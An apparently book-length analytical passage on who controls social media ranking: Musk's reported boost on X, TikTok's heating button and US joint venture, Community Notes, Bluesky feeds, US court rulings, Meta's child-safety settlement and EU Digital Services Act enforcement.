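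The engineers had considered two explanations for Musk's poor numbers. Many people had blocked or muted him in the preceding months. There may also have been a technical fault, since some internal estimates suggested that his posts appeared only about half as often as they should have. If the blocks and mutes were the cause, users had chosen to reduce his reach, and he restored it with one demand. A technical fault would have given him a legitimate complaint, but fixing it would not have required a special multiplier for the owner.

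*Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a ‘disgruntled employee’* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Musk called the article bogus, said its source was an employee with a grudge, and argued that six months of data on his likes and views disproved any unusual boost. He acknowledged a bug that had briefly made replies as prominent as ordinary posts. The reporters stood by their account, and while such a bug could explain why people saw so many of his replies, it could not explain the multiplier they described.

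At the end of March 2023 Twitter published part of its ranking code. Messing (2023), in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, found that the company labelled posts by Musk and fed statistics about them into the system it used to test changes. It kept similar statistics for prominent Democrats and Republicans. This shows that engineers could check how a proposed change would affect the owner's posts before they launched it, though it doesn't prove that the multiplier existed. Messing thought the code fitted reports that engineers worried about Musk's experience of the site. Twitter soon deleted the measuring code from the published version.

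The published code also showed that Twitter was selling higher rankings. A subscription could double the score of a user's posts among non-followers and quadruple it among followers. Messing cautioned that the release left out the trained models, many of the parameters and all the data, so nobody could use it to reconstruct an actual feed.

If Platformer's account is correct, Musk chose the rule in this case, and it served his ends. The engineers understood the change well enough to object, but they expected to lose their jobs if they did. The episode also shows a limit to an owner's power, since Musk could put his posts in front of millions of people but could not make them interested. He had recently fired an engineer who told him that views were falling partly because interest in him had declined.

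### The jump in July 2024

The evidence for a second boost is weaker. On 13 July 2024 a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump, and Musk endorsed Trump shortly afterwards. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) compared Musk's account with those of other prominent political figures between 1 January and 25 October that year. Engagement rose for all of them from about mid-July, but more for Musk. The last column below shows his growth divided by theirs.

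| Measure | Musk | Comparison accounts | Musk's growth relative to theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | +138% | +57% | 2.38 ÷ 1.57 = 1.52 |
| Retweets | +238% | +152% | 3.38 ÷ 2.52 = 1.34 |
| Likes | +186% | +130% | 2.86 ÷ 2.30 = 1.24 |

The gap is widest for views, which depend most directly on distribution. Retweets and likes per view also rose less for Musk than for the others, as one would expect if the software had begun showing his posts to less interested people. But news coverage of the endorsement could have produced the same pattern by sending curious strangers to his account.

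The timing cannot settle the question, because the assassination attempt, the endorsement and any change to the code would all have happened at about the same time. Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election* points out that the paper never mentions the assassination attempt. It adds that the study had not been peer reviewed and covered only ten accounts. The Democratic accounts belonged to politicians, while the Republican ones belonged to commentators and Donald Trump Jr., so the two groups might have reacted differently to the same news. X's published code could not settle the question either, because the company had not updated it since July 2023.

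Graham and Andrejevic say nobody can be sure without access to the company's systems. They would be surprised if Musk were not tilting the platform towards Trump, given what he had reportedly done the year before. His earlier conduct is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show what happened to the ranking in July.

### TikTok's heating button

TikTok staff could choose individual videos to promote. Forbes' *TikTok’s Secret ‘Heating’ Button Can Make Anyone Go Viral* (2023) revealed this practice, known internally as heating. The Daily Beast's *TikTok Reportedly Has a Secret Feature to Make Anyone Go Viral* explains that an employee entered the number of views a video should get, and the system kept showing the video until it reached that number. Staff often used heating to win over influencers and brands. TheWrap's *That Was Easy! TikTok Making Videos Go Viral* reports that employees of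 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, and even contractors had a say in what to promote.

TikTok confirmed that some employees could promote chosen videos by "heating" them. Search Engine Journal's *TikTok Staff Can Decide What Goes Viral* quotes the purpose as to "introduce celebrities and emerging creators". An internal document quoted by Complex said heated videos made up a large portion of daily views, and The Daily Beast puts the share at 1% to 2%. TikTok replied that it heated only 0.002% of videos, according to a marketing blog post, *The Secret “Heating” Button* (Fernandez, 2023).

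Both figures could be right, because one counts views and the other counts videos. If 0.002% of videos received 1% to 2% of views, the average heated video got 500 to 1,000 times as many views as the average video overall. A company can therefore considerably affect what people watch by promoting very few videos.

Heating is an exception to the premise that no person makes these decisions one by one, though the premise still holds for at least 98% of views. Viewers could not tell which videos were heated, because those videos carried no label and looked like any other recommendation. TikTok benefited from the belief that an impartial algorithm chose everything, because that belief made a commercial favour look like popularity.

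### Who controls TikTok's American algorithm

The United States government feared ByteDance and the Chinese government behind it, not TikTok's algorithm itself. In 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban the app unless ByteDance gave up control of its American operations. The law also prohibited any continuing "operational relationship" between ByteDance and those operations, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm.

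A new joint venture took over in January 2026. Fortune (2026) notes that the arrangement looks much like one ByteDance proposed years earlier, and that it still earns ByteDance substantial revenue. Control is divided as follows.

| Part of the American service | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Shares | Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX 45%; affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors 30.1%; ByteDance 19.9%; others the rest |
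| User data and content moderation | The joint venture, with the data on Oracle's servers |
| Recommendation algorithm | ByteDance owns it and licenses it; the joint venture is to retrain, test and update it |
| Advertising and online shopping | ByteDance |

The dispute is over the algorithm. Silver Lake, one of the investors, published the venture's promise to retrain it on American users' data. Retraining changes the predictions, the P in each term of the scoring formula, but it need not change the weights or which reactions are counted. The venture could therefore retrain the model entirely on American data and still use a ranking rule that ByteDance wrote. The public descriptions of the deal do not specify who sets that rule now.

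In *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel accepted that the venture was independent. The office was deciding whether federal employees could use the app on work devices. An earlier law had banned from those devices anything developed or provided by ByteDance or "an entity owned by ByteDance". The office reasoned that "owned" means having a controlling stake, and that ByteDance's 19.9% was too small to qualify. It also reasoned that ByteDance no longer develops the app, because the venture is revising the app's most important component. It relied for its facts on a letter from the venture's own general counsel. Mike Masnick objected on the technology site Techdirt that this was not a plain reading of "owned", and that Americans were still using the same app that officials had called a security nightmare.

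Control of the code may matter more than share ownership. A company that owned no shares could shape what Americans see if it wrote the code and sent the updates, and the largest shareholder might never look at either.

Senator Edward Markey (2026) raised this problem with the venture's president in a letter of 29 May. He asked whether ByteDance had handed over a single copy of the code or still maintained it, and which company would design and train each model. He also doubted that the promised review of the source code could work. TikTok's algorithms contain an estimated two billion lines of code, and according to a Justice Department official, Oracle had estimated that reviewing them would take three years. Even then, a reviewer would have to distinguish a harmful adjustment from an ordinary commercial one. Markey imagined ByteDance hiding a malicious change in an urgent security update.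 The venture would have to release the update unchecked or leave users exposed while it reviewed the code. Wiener had made the same point about machines that act faster than people can examine them, but here the danger comes from another company.

The dispute was still open at the end of 2026. Investors in TikTok's competitors had sued in March, and *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend (2026)* alleges that the deal lets ByteDance keep pushing propaganda to Americans and taking their data. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, citing The Information, reported that a House committee had scheduled a public discussion with TikTok for 15 December, after the company pulled out of a similar one in August. In November the German and Austrian governments announced an attempt to buy TikTok's European business, which TikTok called "nonsense". Leerssen (2026), in *Should Europe Replicate the US TikTok Deal?*, finds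 the case for local ownership plausible but unproven, and says researchers still need to find out whether the American sale changed the platform's policies in practice.

ByteDance refused to give up the algorithm in the negotiations and still owns it, despite a law written to end the company's role. This is better evidence of its power than the fact that governments fought over it, because governments can be wrong about what they fear. ByteDance showed the second half of power, the ability to keep an arrangement in place, and the software contributed nothing to that.

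### Why small effects can add up to a great deal of power

Political philosophers use the term "automated influence" for systems that collect people's data, analyse it and show each person something meant to change what they do. Advertising, search and feeds all work this way. One kind of objection is that a system can wrong an individual in a particular encounter by invading her privacy, exploiting her or manipulating her. Another concerns the social structure that all these encounters produce, including who ends up with knowledge, money and power.

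Musk's multiplier shows why the structural objection matters. A user who scrolls past one unwanted post loses perhaps a second and has little to complain about. Even a hundred million such complaints added together leave out the main effect, which is that Musk gained an audience nobody else could have.

For the same reason, a user gains little protection by refusing to share her data. If enough others share theirs, the platform can learn how people like her behave and apply that model to her using the little she cannot avoid revealing, so her refusal changes almost nothing. She can leave the platform, but she then loses contact with everyone who stays.

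Lazar adds that governing how other people deal with one another is justified only if the person doing it has good aims, uses the power properly, and has the authority to use it. If Musk had used his multiplier to spread flood warnings, the result would have been better, but his claim to decide what everyone sees would still have rested on his having bought the company.

In *The Ascendance Of Algorithmic Tyranny*, Törnberg and Uitermark argue that decentralised systems can be a means of control. A factory owner in Henry Ford's day gave orders and wanted obedience, whereas a platform encourages people to do as they like and adjusts the conditions they act in, so even rebellious users supply it with posts and attention. Musk has described X as a collective "super-intelligence" made up of billions of interactions. Törnberg and Uitermark reply that X, unlike an ant colony, has an owner who can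 change the settings. They are right, but Narayanan's objection that changing the settings doesn't give the owner control over the results still applies.

### Blame and the nearest human

Even if owners hold the power, they often avoid blame when something goes wrong. Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had come to rely on automation, had moments to understand a confusing situation. Much of the public discussion afterwards was about their mistakes.

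Twitter's engineers were in a similar position. They had built a model that predicted how users would react, and when users reacted less to Musk, the engineers faced being fired. Facebook's editors were also blamed for the false story about Megyn Kelly, although the company had just cut the work that would have made them read it.

Elish's argument is a reason not to infer power from blame, and it applies to famous owners too. When a feed fills with hostile posts, it is easy to blame the chief executive, even if the cause is a ranking weight that an unknown team set years earlier. Blaming "the algorithm" holds no one responsible, which was Kalfon's complaint about government databases. The ability to override the result is better evidence of power than blame is.

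### Companies and software without a human will

The argument that owners hold the power is simplest when one person gives an order. Most companies don't work that way. Facebook, for example, arrived at its MSI weights through surveys, experiments, meetings and compromises. If a company can hold power even when no single member made the decision, then Samuel's argument that machines cannot hold power because they have no will is worth reconsidering.

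Christian List compares organisations with AI systems in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He counts something as an agent if it represents how the world is, has aims for how the world should be, and can act on both. A well-organised company meets these conditions. It has no brain or feelings of its own, and its decisions can differ from its members' views.

Suppose three managers must decide whether to launch a new ranking. Under company policy, they vote on two questions and launch it if a majority answers yes to each.

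| Manager | Will it keep users? | Is it safe? | Would this manager launch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The company launches the ranking because of its managers' votes and its policy, although two of the three managers oppose the launch. People would still say the company used its power over its users. If a company can have power without a single human mind behind each decision, the lack of such a mind is not enough to rule out power in software.

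Samuel's supporters could answer that every part of the company's decision came from someone with a will. That difference is real but smaller than it looks, because rankings also come from the reactions of millions of people who have wills.

As with Samuel's checkers program, a better test is whether the company and its software can each protect their position. ByteDance can own property, sign a licence, hire lawyers and refuse to sell, and TikTok's recommendation system can't. List's comparison therefore removes one objection to the idea that machines hold power, but doesn't support that idea. It also suggests a third possibility, that software is becoming part of how a company makes its decisions, as a committee is. The company would still hold the power, even if people did less and less of the deciding.

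### Notes that no employee picks

Users have the best claim to influence where they vote on something deliberately. On X they do this through Community Notes, which adds short explanations to misleading posts. Twitter started it in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. It works in four steps:

1. A volunteer contributor writes a note about a post.
2. Other contributors rate the note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0).
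3. Software fits a statistical model to all the ratings by a method called matrix factorisation.
4. X shows the note to everyone if the model's score for it is high enough.

The model divides each rating into parts:

predicted rating = constant + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint factor × note's viewpoint factor)

The constant is the general level of ratings, and the rater term allows for people who are generous or strict. The product at the end is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The software calculates the viewpoint factors from who tends to agree with whom, without being given anyone's political leaning. The note term is the remaining support that shared viewpoints cannot explain. The published threshold for showing a note is a note term of 0.40, but the note also needs enough ratings and has to pass further checks.

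Suppose the constant is 0.3, all rater terms are zero, and raters on the two sides have viewpoint factors of +1 and −1. Two notes each get ten ratings, eight of them "helpful".

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the +1 side | 8 of 8 | 4 of 5 |
| Helpful ratings from the −1 side | 0 of 2 | 4 of 5 |
| Note term | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Note's viewpoint factor | 0.5 | 0 |
| Result | X does not show it | X shows it |

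For note A, the model predicts 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 on one side and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 on the other, which matches the ratings exactly. Most of its support came from one side, so it fails. For note B, the model predicts 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 on both sides, and the note passes. In an ordinary vote, the two notes would have tied. The real software also penalises large values, more heavily for the note term than for the viewpoint factors, so it attributes support to shared viewpoint where possible.

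This rule makes it hard for one political camp to take over the notes by outnumbering the other. But because the rule requires agreement rather than accuracy, a true correction will not appear if one side refuses to accept it. This is most likely on the most divisive subjects. A group could also try to cheat by rating like its opponents for a while, so that the software counts its members as part of the other side.

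The raters chose note B together, with no employee involved in the choice and no rater deciding alone. They knew they were voting, unlike someone whose pause over a video counts as a vote for more like it. But X made the rule, requiring notes to have support from both sides and setting the threshold at 0.40. If X raised the threshold to 0.55, note B would disappear even though no rater had changed their mind.

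X also publishes the code and ratings for Community Notes, so outsiders can rerun the calculation and check whether the company followed its own rule. They can do much less with the main feed, but they have no say in the Community Notes rule either. In February 2025 Musk said that governments and the traditional media were gaming Community Notes and that he would fix it, which contributors had no power to do.

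### When software writes the notes

Since July 2025 X has also let outside developers connect AI programs that write notes. People still rate these notes and can reject them, and an AI-written note needs the same agreement among raters with different viewpoints as any other note.

That right could become less valuable as the number of drafts grows. If programs produce a thousand notes a day and the raters have time for a hundred, whatever selects those hundred strongly influences the outcome. A program that learns from past ratings may also become good at writing notes that both sides find agreeable, even if some of them leave out an awkward fact. On the other hand, programs can keep checking dull claims that volunteers ignore, and more posts might get a correction in time to matter.

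### Choosing a feed on Bluesky

Bluesky, a social network that resembles Twitter, gives users more control over the ranking rule. Anyone with the skill can run their own feed on a separate server. When a user opens the feed, that server sends the app an ordered list of posts to display. One feed might show only photographs of birds, and another might rank posts by likes but ignore replies, so that arguments don't raise a post's rank. Users can follow several feeds and drop any of them immediately. Bluesky said in late October 2025 that it had passed 40 million registered users, but that figure counts accounts, and we can't infer from it how many people use feeds built by outsiders.

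On Bluesky, whoever writes a feed sets its ranking rule and readers decide whether to use it, whereas X and TikTok keep both powers. Bluesky still designs the app, chooses what newcomers see first and moderates content. Most readers cannot write a feed, so they pick from other people's, and they may know no more about how a popular feed works than about how TikTok's does. But they can easily leave a feed and keep their accounts, friends and old posts, while someone who leaves X because of its ranking loses most of these.

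Users can also put pressure on a company without any such tools if they matter enough to its income. Early in 2026, TikTok Shop told American merchants that they would have to use its delivery programme and pay a fee for it. Sellers protested, some threatened to leave, and the company dropped the plan in February, according to *TikTok Shop* (2026), a summary of Business Insider's reporting by the German trade site etailment. The sellers knew the rule and what it would cost them, and they could take their goods elsewhere. Someone who dislikes how a feed ranks posts usually doesn't know the rule or how it affects them, and often cannot go elsewhere.

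## 2022 to 2026: courts and regulators decide who answers for automated choices

TikTok's merchants threatened to leave the platform. Users who cannot make that threat depend on courts and governments to change how a platform works. In the United States, judges usually begin by asking whose speech an automated choice is, because the answer affects whether the government may regulate the choice and whether an injured person can sue over it. European Union law instead gives platforms duties and lets regulators fine those that neglect them, whether a person or a program made the choice.

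### Whose speech is a feed?

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws limiting how large platforms could remove, demote or label posts. The Texas law forbade them to do so because of a post's viewpoint. Two trade associations sued under the First Amendment, which bars American governments from restricting speech. The US Supreme Court returned both cases to the lower courts in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) because those courts had not examined everything the laws covered.

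Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion nevertheless explained how the First Amendment applies to Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. The court had previously ruled that Florida could not make a newspaper print politicians' replies, and that Massachusetts could not make parade organisers admit a group whose message they did not want. In both cases, someone was combining other people's speech into their own product. Kagan reasoned that Facebook and YouTube do the same when they apply their published content standards. She said it made no difference that they accept most posts, because the parade organisers had also admitted nearly everyone.

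Kagan knew that algorithms make most of these decisions. She still treated the result as the company's expression, because people there had decided which messages they disfavoured and had written algorithms to apply those preferences. She found the editorial choice in the rule, so no person had to approve each decision.

In a footnote, the majority said it was not considering "feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online" without regard to content standards. Much of what real feeds do is respond to behaviour, but they apply content standards too. Facebook could argue that giving comments a high weight expresses its belief in the value of conversation, which is how Zuckerberg presented the 2018 change. A state could answer that the weight conveys no message because it is the same for a kind comment and a cruel one. The Supreme Court has not decided between these arguments.

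Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling protects. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reads it as covering personalised feeds that apply a company's own rules, whether by algorithm or not. *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* (McBrien, 2024) emphasises the ruling's limits. McBrien, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), expects platforms to bear a substantial burden of proof when they claim protection for choices that do not enforce content rules.

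### Justice Barrett's question

Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority but wrote separately about three ways of using software. If people decide to exclude posts that promote a certain candidate and build an algorithm to delete them, she thought the First Amendment protects their choice even though no person reviews the deletions. She was less sure about an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. She also asked whether any human has made an expressive choice if owners "hand the reins to an AI tool" to remove "hateful" content and a language model determines what counts as hateful.

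Barrett left the question open, but her answer could decide a future case because only five justices, including her, joined the part of the opinion about feeds. Justice Samuel Alito raised a similar doubt in an opinion that Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch joined. He calculated that Facebook and YouTube each produce about 1.3 billion times as much data a day as an issue of *The New York Times* contains. No human could review more than a tiny fraction of it, and he noted that even the people who program AI systems may not understand the systems' decisions.

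Some commentators welcomed Barrett's approach. *Going Granular with the Tech Savvy Justice Barrett*, from the Washington think tank AEI, argues that her preference for examining each function of each platform should influence how companies challenge laws and how legislators write them. In the podcast episode *Barrett's Moody Concurrence*, Corbin Barthold of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, calls her opinion "oddly popular, wholly wrong" and maintains that the First Amendment protects algorithms and AI. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, supports the majority's comparison between platforms and newspapers but acknowledges that Barrett's exceptions could narrow it.

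Courts could also protect the audience instead of the speaker. *Content Moderation and the First Amendment* discusses the theory that the First Amendment covers a message if people have an interest in receiving it, even if an AI system sent it without meaningful human involvement. If courts accepted that theory, it would not matter whether Barrett could find a human choice. The same article argues that the best way to limit *Moody* would be to exclude monopolists, because other limits depend on arbitrary distinctions.

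Barrett's hypothetical is harder than it looks because people also delegate to people. An editor may tell a deputy to reject hateful letters and leave her to decide what "hateful" means. The newspaper keeps its protection, but the deputy has speech rights of her own, and the editor can read the letters page and correct her. A company that tests its AI tool on sample posts and changes the instructions when it dislikes the results is in a similar position to the editor. If nobody at the company ever checks what the tool removes, Barrett's doubt is much more serious.

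If courts found that an AI system had made a choice and no human had, the company would lose part of its defence against regulation, and lawmakers would have more freedom to change how the system works. The system would gain nothing, since it has no constitutional rights to assert. In this area of law, such a ruling would mostly transfer power from companies to governments.

### What a company risks by claiming the speech

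A company that claims a feed as its own expression may also be liable for it. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, protects online services from most lawsuits over information that someone else provided, but this protection may not apply if a recommendation is the platform's own speech.

The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit took that step in *Anderson v. TikTok* in August 2024, less than two months after *Moody*. TikTok had recommended a "Blackout Challenge" video, which showed a self-choking dare, to ten-year-old Nylah Anderson. She died attempting the dare, and her mother sued. The court reasoned that if curating other people's videos is the platform's own speech under the First Amendment, it must also be so under Section 230. TeachPrivacy, a blog that supports the ruling, quotes the conclusion that TikTok's algorithm was the company's own "expressive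 activity". The court let the claims about the recommendation proceed without deciding whether TikTok was liable for the death.

*Moody* did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, and TikTok's feed relies heavily on behaviour. The Third Circuit answered that TikTok also considers age and other demographic information. This answer is weak because age, like viewing history, is a fact about the user and not a content standard. *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning* (McBrien, 2024) therefore supports the outcome but not the reasoning. McBrien thinks Section 230 should not block a claim that TikTok's own design caused harm, and a court could say so without calling the design speech.

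Eric Goldman, a law professor, also rejects the outcome in a response titled *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit*. His worry is understandable because nearly every service that displays other people's posts has to order them somehow. If ordering posts makes them the service's own speech, very little of Section 230's protection is left. The court did suggest that a video found through a search might be different from one that TikTok chose to promote.

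Other courts have not followed the Third Circuit. In February 2025 the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit rejected a claim against Facebook by the daughter of a man killed in the 2015 church shooting in Charleston. It held that ranking other people's posts is part of publishing them, which Section 230 protects. In July 2025 a New York appeals court dismissed claims against platforms over the 2022 supermarket shooting in Buffalo. It reasoned that Section 230 protects the platforms if their recommendations are other people's speech, and the First Amendment protects them if the recommendations are their own speech.

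The Federalist Society's *Let the Algorithm Speak* summarises the alternative in *Anderson* as an inverse relationship, in which more constitutional protection means less immunity from lawsuits. This is fairer because it treats platforms like newspapers, which may choose what to print but can be sued over it. Under the New York court's view, a platform has the same freedom to choose but not the liability, so an injured person may have no one to hold responsible.

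California has tried to regulate feed algorithms directly by restricting personalised feeds for children. A trade association challenged the law, but the Ninth Circuit held that a court could examine how the law applied to individual companies only if those companies took part. Meta then sued in its own name (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2025). Cases like this one require courts to examine a particular feed closely, as Barrett recommended.

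### Lawsuits over design

Lawyers for young people avoided part of the speech question by suing over features such as infinite scroll, which never reaches the end of a page, and autoplay, which starts the next video by itself. They argued that social media companies had designed these features to create compulsive habits. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent towards a young woman who said her addiction had led to depression and anxiety. Cyprus Mail's *Social media giants face thousands of US lawsuits* (2026) gives the damages as $4.2 million from Meta and $1.8 million from Google. The judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, and both companies appealed.

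The jury held the companies responsible for the design they chose, even though software had selected each video. But design and content are difficult to separate. An endless feed of bus timetables would not be addictive, so a feed's content matters too. If juries blame the scroll for harm that particular videos caused, they may in effect be punishing speech. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) calls Meta "a terrible company" but still cautions people against celebrating the verdicts.

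A much larger case followed in August. Twenty-nine states had sued Meta in 2023 for allegedly designing Facebook and Instagram to addict children and concealing the risks. The Ninth Circuit refused to stop the trial over Section 230, as the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order* (2026) announced. Meta settled in the trial's second week while continuing to deny the allegations. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that it would pay up to $17 billion over ten years and accept several changes for users under 18:

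- a two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift
- no notifications at night or during school hours
- no display of the number of likes on their posts
- the option of a feed that is not personalised

An independent auditor will have broad access to company information and can report to the states' attorneys general. The agreement needed a judge's approval, but it has more practical effect than a single verdict because it would change the product for every American teenager who uses it under their real age.

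The terms still let Meta decide how to weight reactions in its ordinary feed. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) objects that Meta would continue to make its money by holding young people's attention. Teenagers may also not switch to the new feed option. The National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* cites an internal document that the states used at trial, which showed that only 1.8% of teenagers had used Instagram's "Take a Break" feature. The time limit is more likely to have an effect because it applies unless a parent removes it. According to EPIC, parents will also be able to make the chronological feed the default.

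Meta was apparently unwilling to settle on terms that made its apps much less absorbing while its rivals' apps stayed the same. About $5 billion of the settlement payment depends on YouTube, TikTok and Snap reaching similar agreements, and the two-hour limit would fall to one hour if they did.

At the end of October, over 3,300 lawsuits by young people and their families were still pending in California's state courts, and more than 1,000 school districts had sued. Jury selection for the second Los Angeles trial began that month, but Meta settled with both plaintiffs. The trial was then expected to continue against Snap alone, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). Settlements compensate people sooner than appeals do, but they also keep higher courts from deciding how far a company is responsible for its feed.

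### The European Union's list of duties

The Florida and Texas laws had also required platforms to explain each removal. One American appeals court thought this would be "unduly burdensome" for companies that make millions of such decisions a day. Alito pointed out that "the sky has not fallen" in Europe, where the same companies already had to give explanations.

He was referring to the Digital Services Act (DSA), which the EU adopted in 2022 and has applied in full since February 2024. Its strictest duties fall on "very large" platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

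| Duty | What the platform must do | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Tell users why it removed or demoted their post, and whether it used automated means | All services that host users' content |
| Appeals | Accept free complaints for six months and have qualified staff supervise the decisions | Platforms, except small firms |
| Ranking parameters | Explain the main criteria for recommendations and why some matter more than others | Platforms, except small firms |
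| Feed without profiling | Offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on a profile of the user | Very large platforms |
| Risk assessment | Examine each year how its systems, including ranking, may harm rights, elections, health or children, and reduce the risks | Very large platforms |
| Researcher access | Give approved researchers data for studying these risks | Very large platforms |

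None of these duties depends on whether a human made an editorial choice. A platform that lets a language model remove posts must give reasons and hear appeals just as if an employee had removed them. The DSA also bars platforms from deciding appeals by automated means alone, so a person must be involved when a user objects. Danaher feared that reviewers like these might have no means of questioning the system. The DSA reduces that danger by requiring qualified staff, but it cannot guarantee that they have enough time to examine a decision and disagree with it.

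The right to reasons also doesn't cover most individual decisions in a feed. A platform must explain itself when it demotes a post for breaking its rules, but not when a post reaches few people because the model predicts few reactions to it. Nobody can appeal these ordinary ranking decisions.

The duty to explain ranking parameters does not require a platform to publish the ranking rule itself. A platform can truthfully write that comments matter more than likes without disclosing whether the weight is 2 or 30. In the example of the two posts, a weight of 2 puts post A first and a weight of 30 puts post B first.

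Researcher access could eventually provide the missing detail. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to request internal data if a national authority approves their project. This is an improvement on the 2020 election studies, which depended on Meta's permission. Companies can still ask the authority to amend a request if it would expose trade secrets or create a security risk.

Risk assessment gives regulators their most direct way to influence the rule a recommender system follows, because the DSA lists changes to these systems among the possible remedies. But each company writes its own assessment, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, must show that the assessment is inadequate. Sarah K (2026) describes this year's cases as a test of those assessments in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a review for the Center for Countering Digital Hate,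 a campaign group.

### A Dutch test of the feed without profiling

In 2025, Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, took Meta to court over the feeds on Facebook and Instagram. Both apps already offered a chronological feed without profiling, but the group complained that the option was hard to find and that the apps switched back to the profiled feed when a user closed and reopened them.

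On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Meta's practice broke the DSA (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*). The judge wrote that the DSA was meant to give users "genuine autonomy, freedom of choice, and control" (quoted in Bits of Freedom, *Meta implements and appeals court orders*). Meta had two weeks to make the choice permanent and easy to find, or it would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million.

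One reason for the hurry was the Dutch election on 29 October. Meta argued that it could not change the apps so quickly. The day before the vote, an appeal court suspended the order until the end of the year. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's decision in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) records that Meta made the changes on 6 January, 96 days after the ruling, and that about 4% of users would not see them until mid-March.

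By then Meta had stopped contesting the finding of a breach in this appeal, though it planned to contest it in a full trial. The court upheld the order on 10 March and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, because Meta would have reached the old limit after 50 days. It refused Bits of Freedom's request to raise the maximum to €100 million and rejected the group's complaint that the small arrow leading to the other feed on Instagram was too obscure.

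A small organisation used a general law to make Meta, one of the world's largest companies, redesign its apps within about three months, which is fast for a lawsuit. The court enforced the right even though Meta said it disagreed. But the order came too late to help voters and applied only to Dutch users. It gave them reliable access to a different ranking rule but left the ranking of the profiled feed unchanged. The trial on X suggests that switching may also fail to undo the effects of years of ranking.

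### How often and how fast

Appeals are by far the most common way to override a platform's decision in Europe. Users have appealed about 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms since 2024, and the platforms reversed about 30% of them, according to the European Commission. Users can then go to an independent dispute body, whose decisions do not bind the platform. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

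People mostly appeal when they think they have a good case, and the few who go on to an outside body are probably more certain still, so these rates do not mean that a third or a half of all moderation decisions are wrong. Most of the billions of decisions that platforms report to the Commission's public database are never appealed. The figures do show that the right to override single decisions exists in practice. But a reversal restores only one post, and if the same classifier keeps removing similar posts, each user has to complain separately unless the company uses the reversals to correct the classifier.

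The Commission acts less often, but it can demand larger changes. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, a German news report, counts 20 preliminary findings of a breach and three fines: €550 million for AliExpress and €200 million for Temu, both online shops, and €120 million for X. The fine against X concerned its misleading blue check marks, its advertising records and its obstruction of researchers, not its ranking. The Commission answers critics of its slowness by saying that its decisions must survive in court and that it wants better services more than fines.

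In 2026 the European Commission began to challenge ranking itself. In July it reached a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram were addictive by design, and MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) lists personalised recommendations among the features it objected to. In November it made a similar finding about TikTok's "For You" feed, which it said could draw people into "rabbit holes" of videos about subjects such as depression and body image. Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* reports that the Commission considers TikTok's existing safeguards ineffective and wants the company to redesign the feed. TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate". If the finding becomes final, it could cost TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

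The Commission describes rabbit holes more strongly than some of the experimental evidence supports. The YouTube bots did not drift towards more extreme videos, but that evidence concerns political videos, not videos about eating disorders on TikTok. To meet its own standard of proof, the Commission will have to show how TikTok's ranking affects vulnerable users.

| Case | Time taken | What changed |
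|---|---|---|
| Bits of Freedom against Meta | About three months from ruling to new design | Access to another ranking rule |
| Commission against Meta over reporting and appeals | About a year from preliminary finding to commitments, then four months to carry them out | How users report posts and contest single decisions |
| US states against Meta | Three years from lawsuit to settlement | Teenagers' time limits and feed options |
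| Commission against TikTok's "For You" feed | 33 months from opening the case to a preliminary finding | Nothing yet, but a final decision could change the ranking rule |

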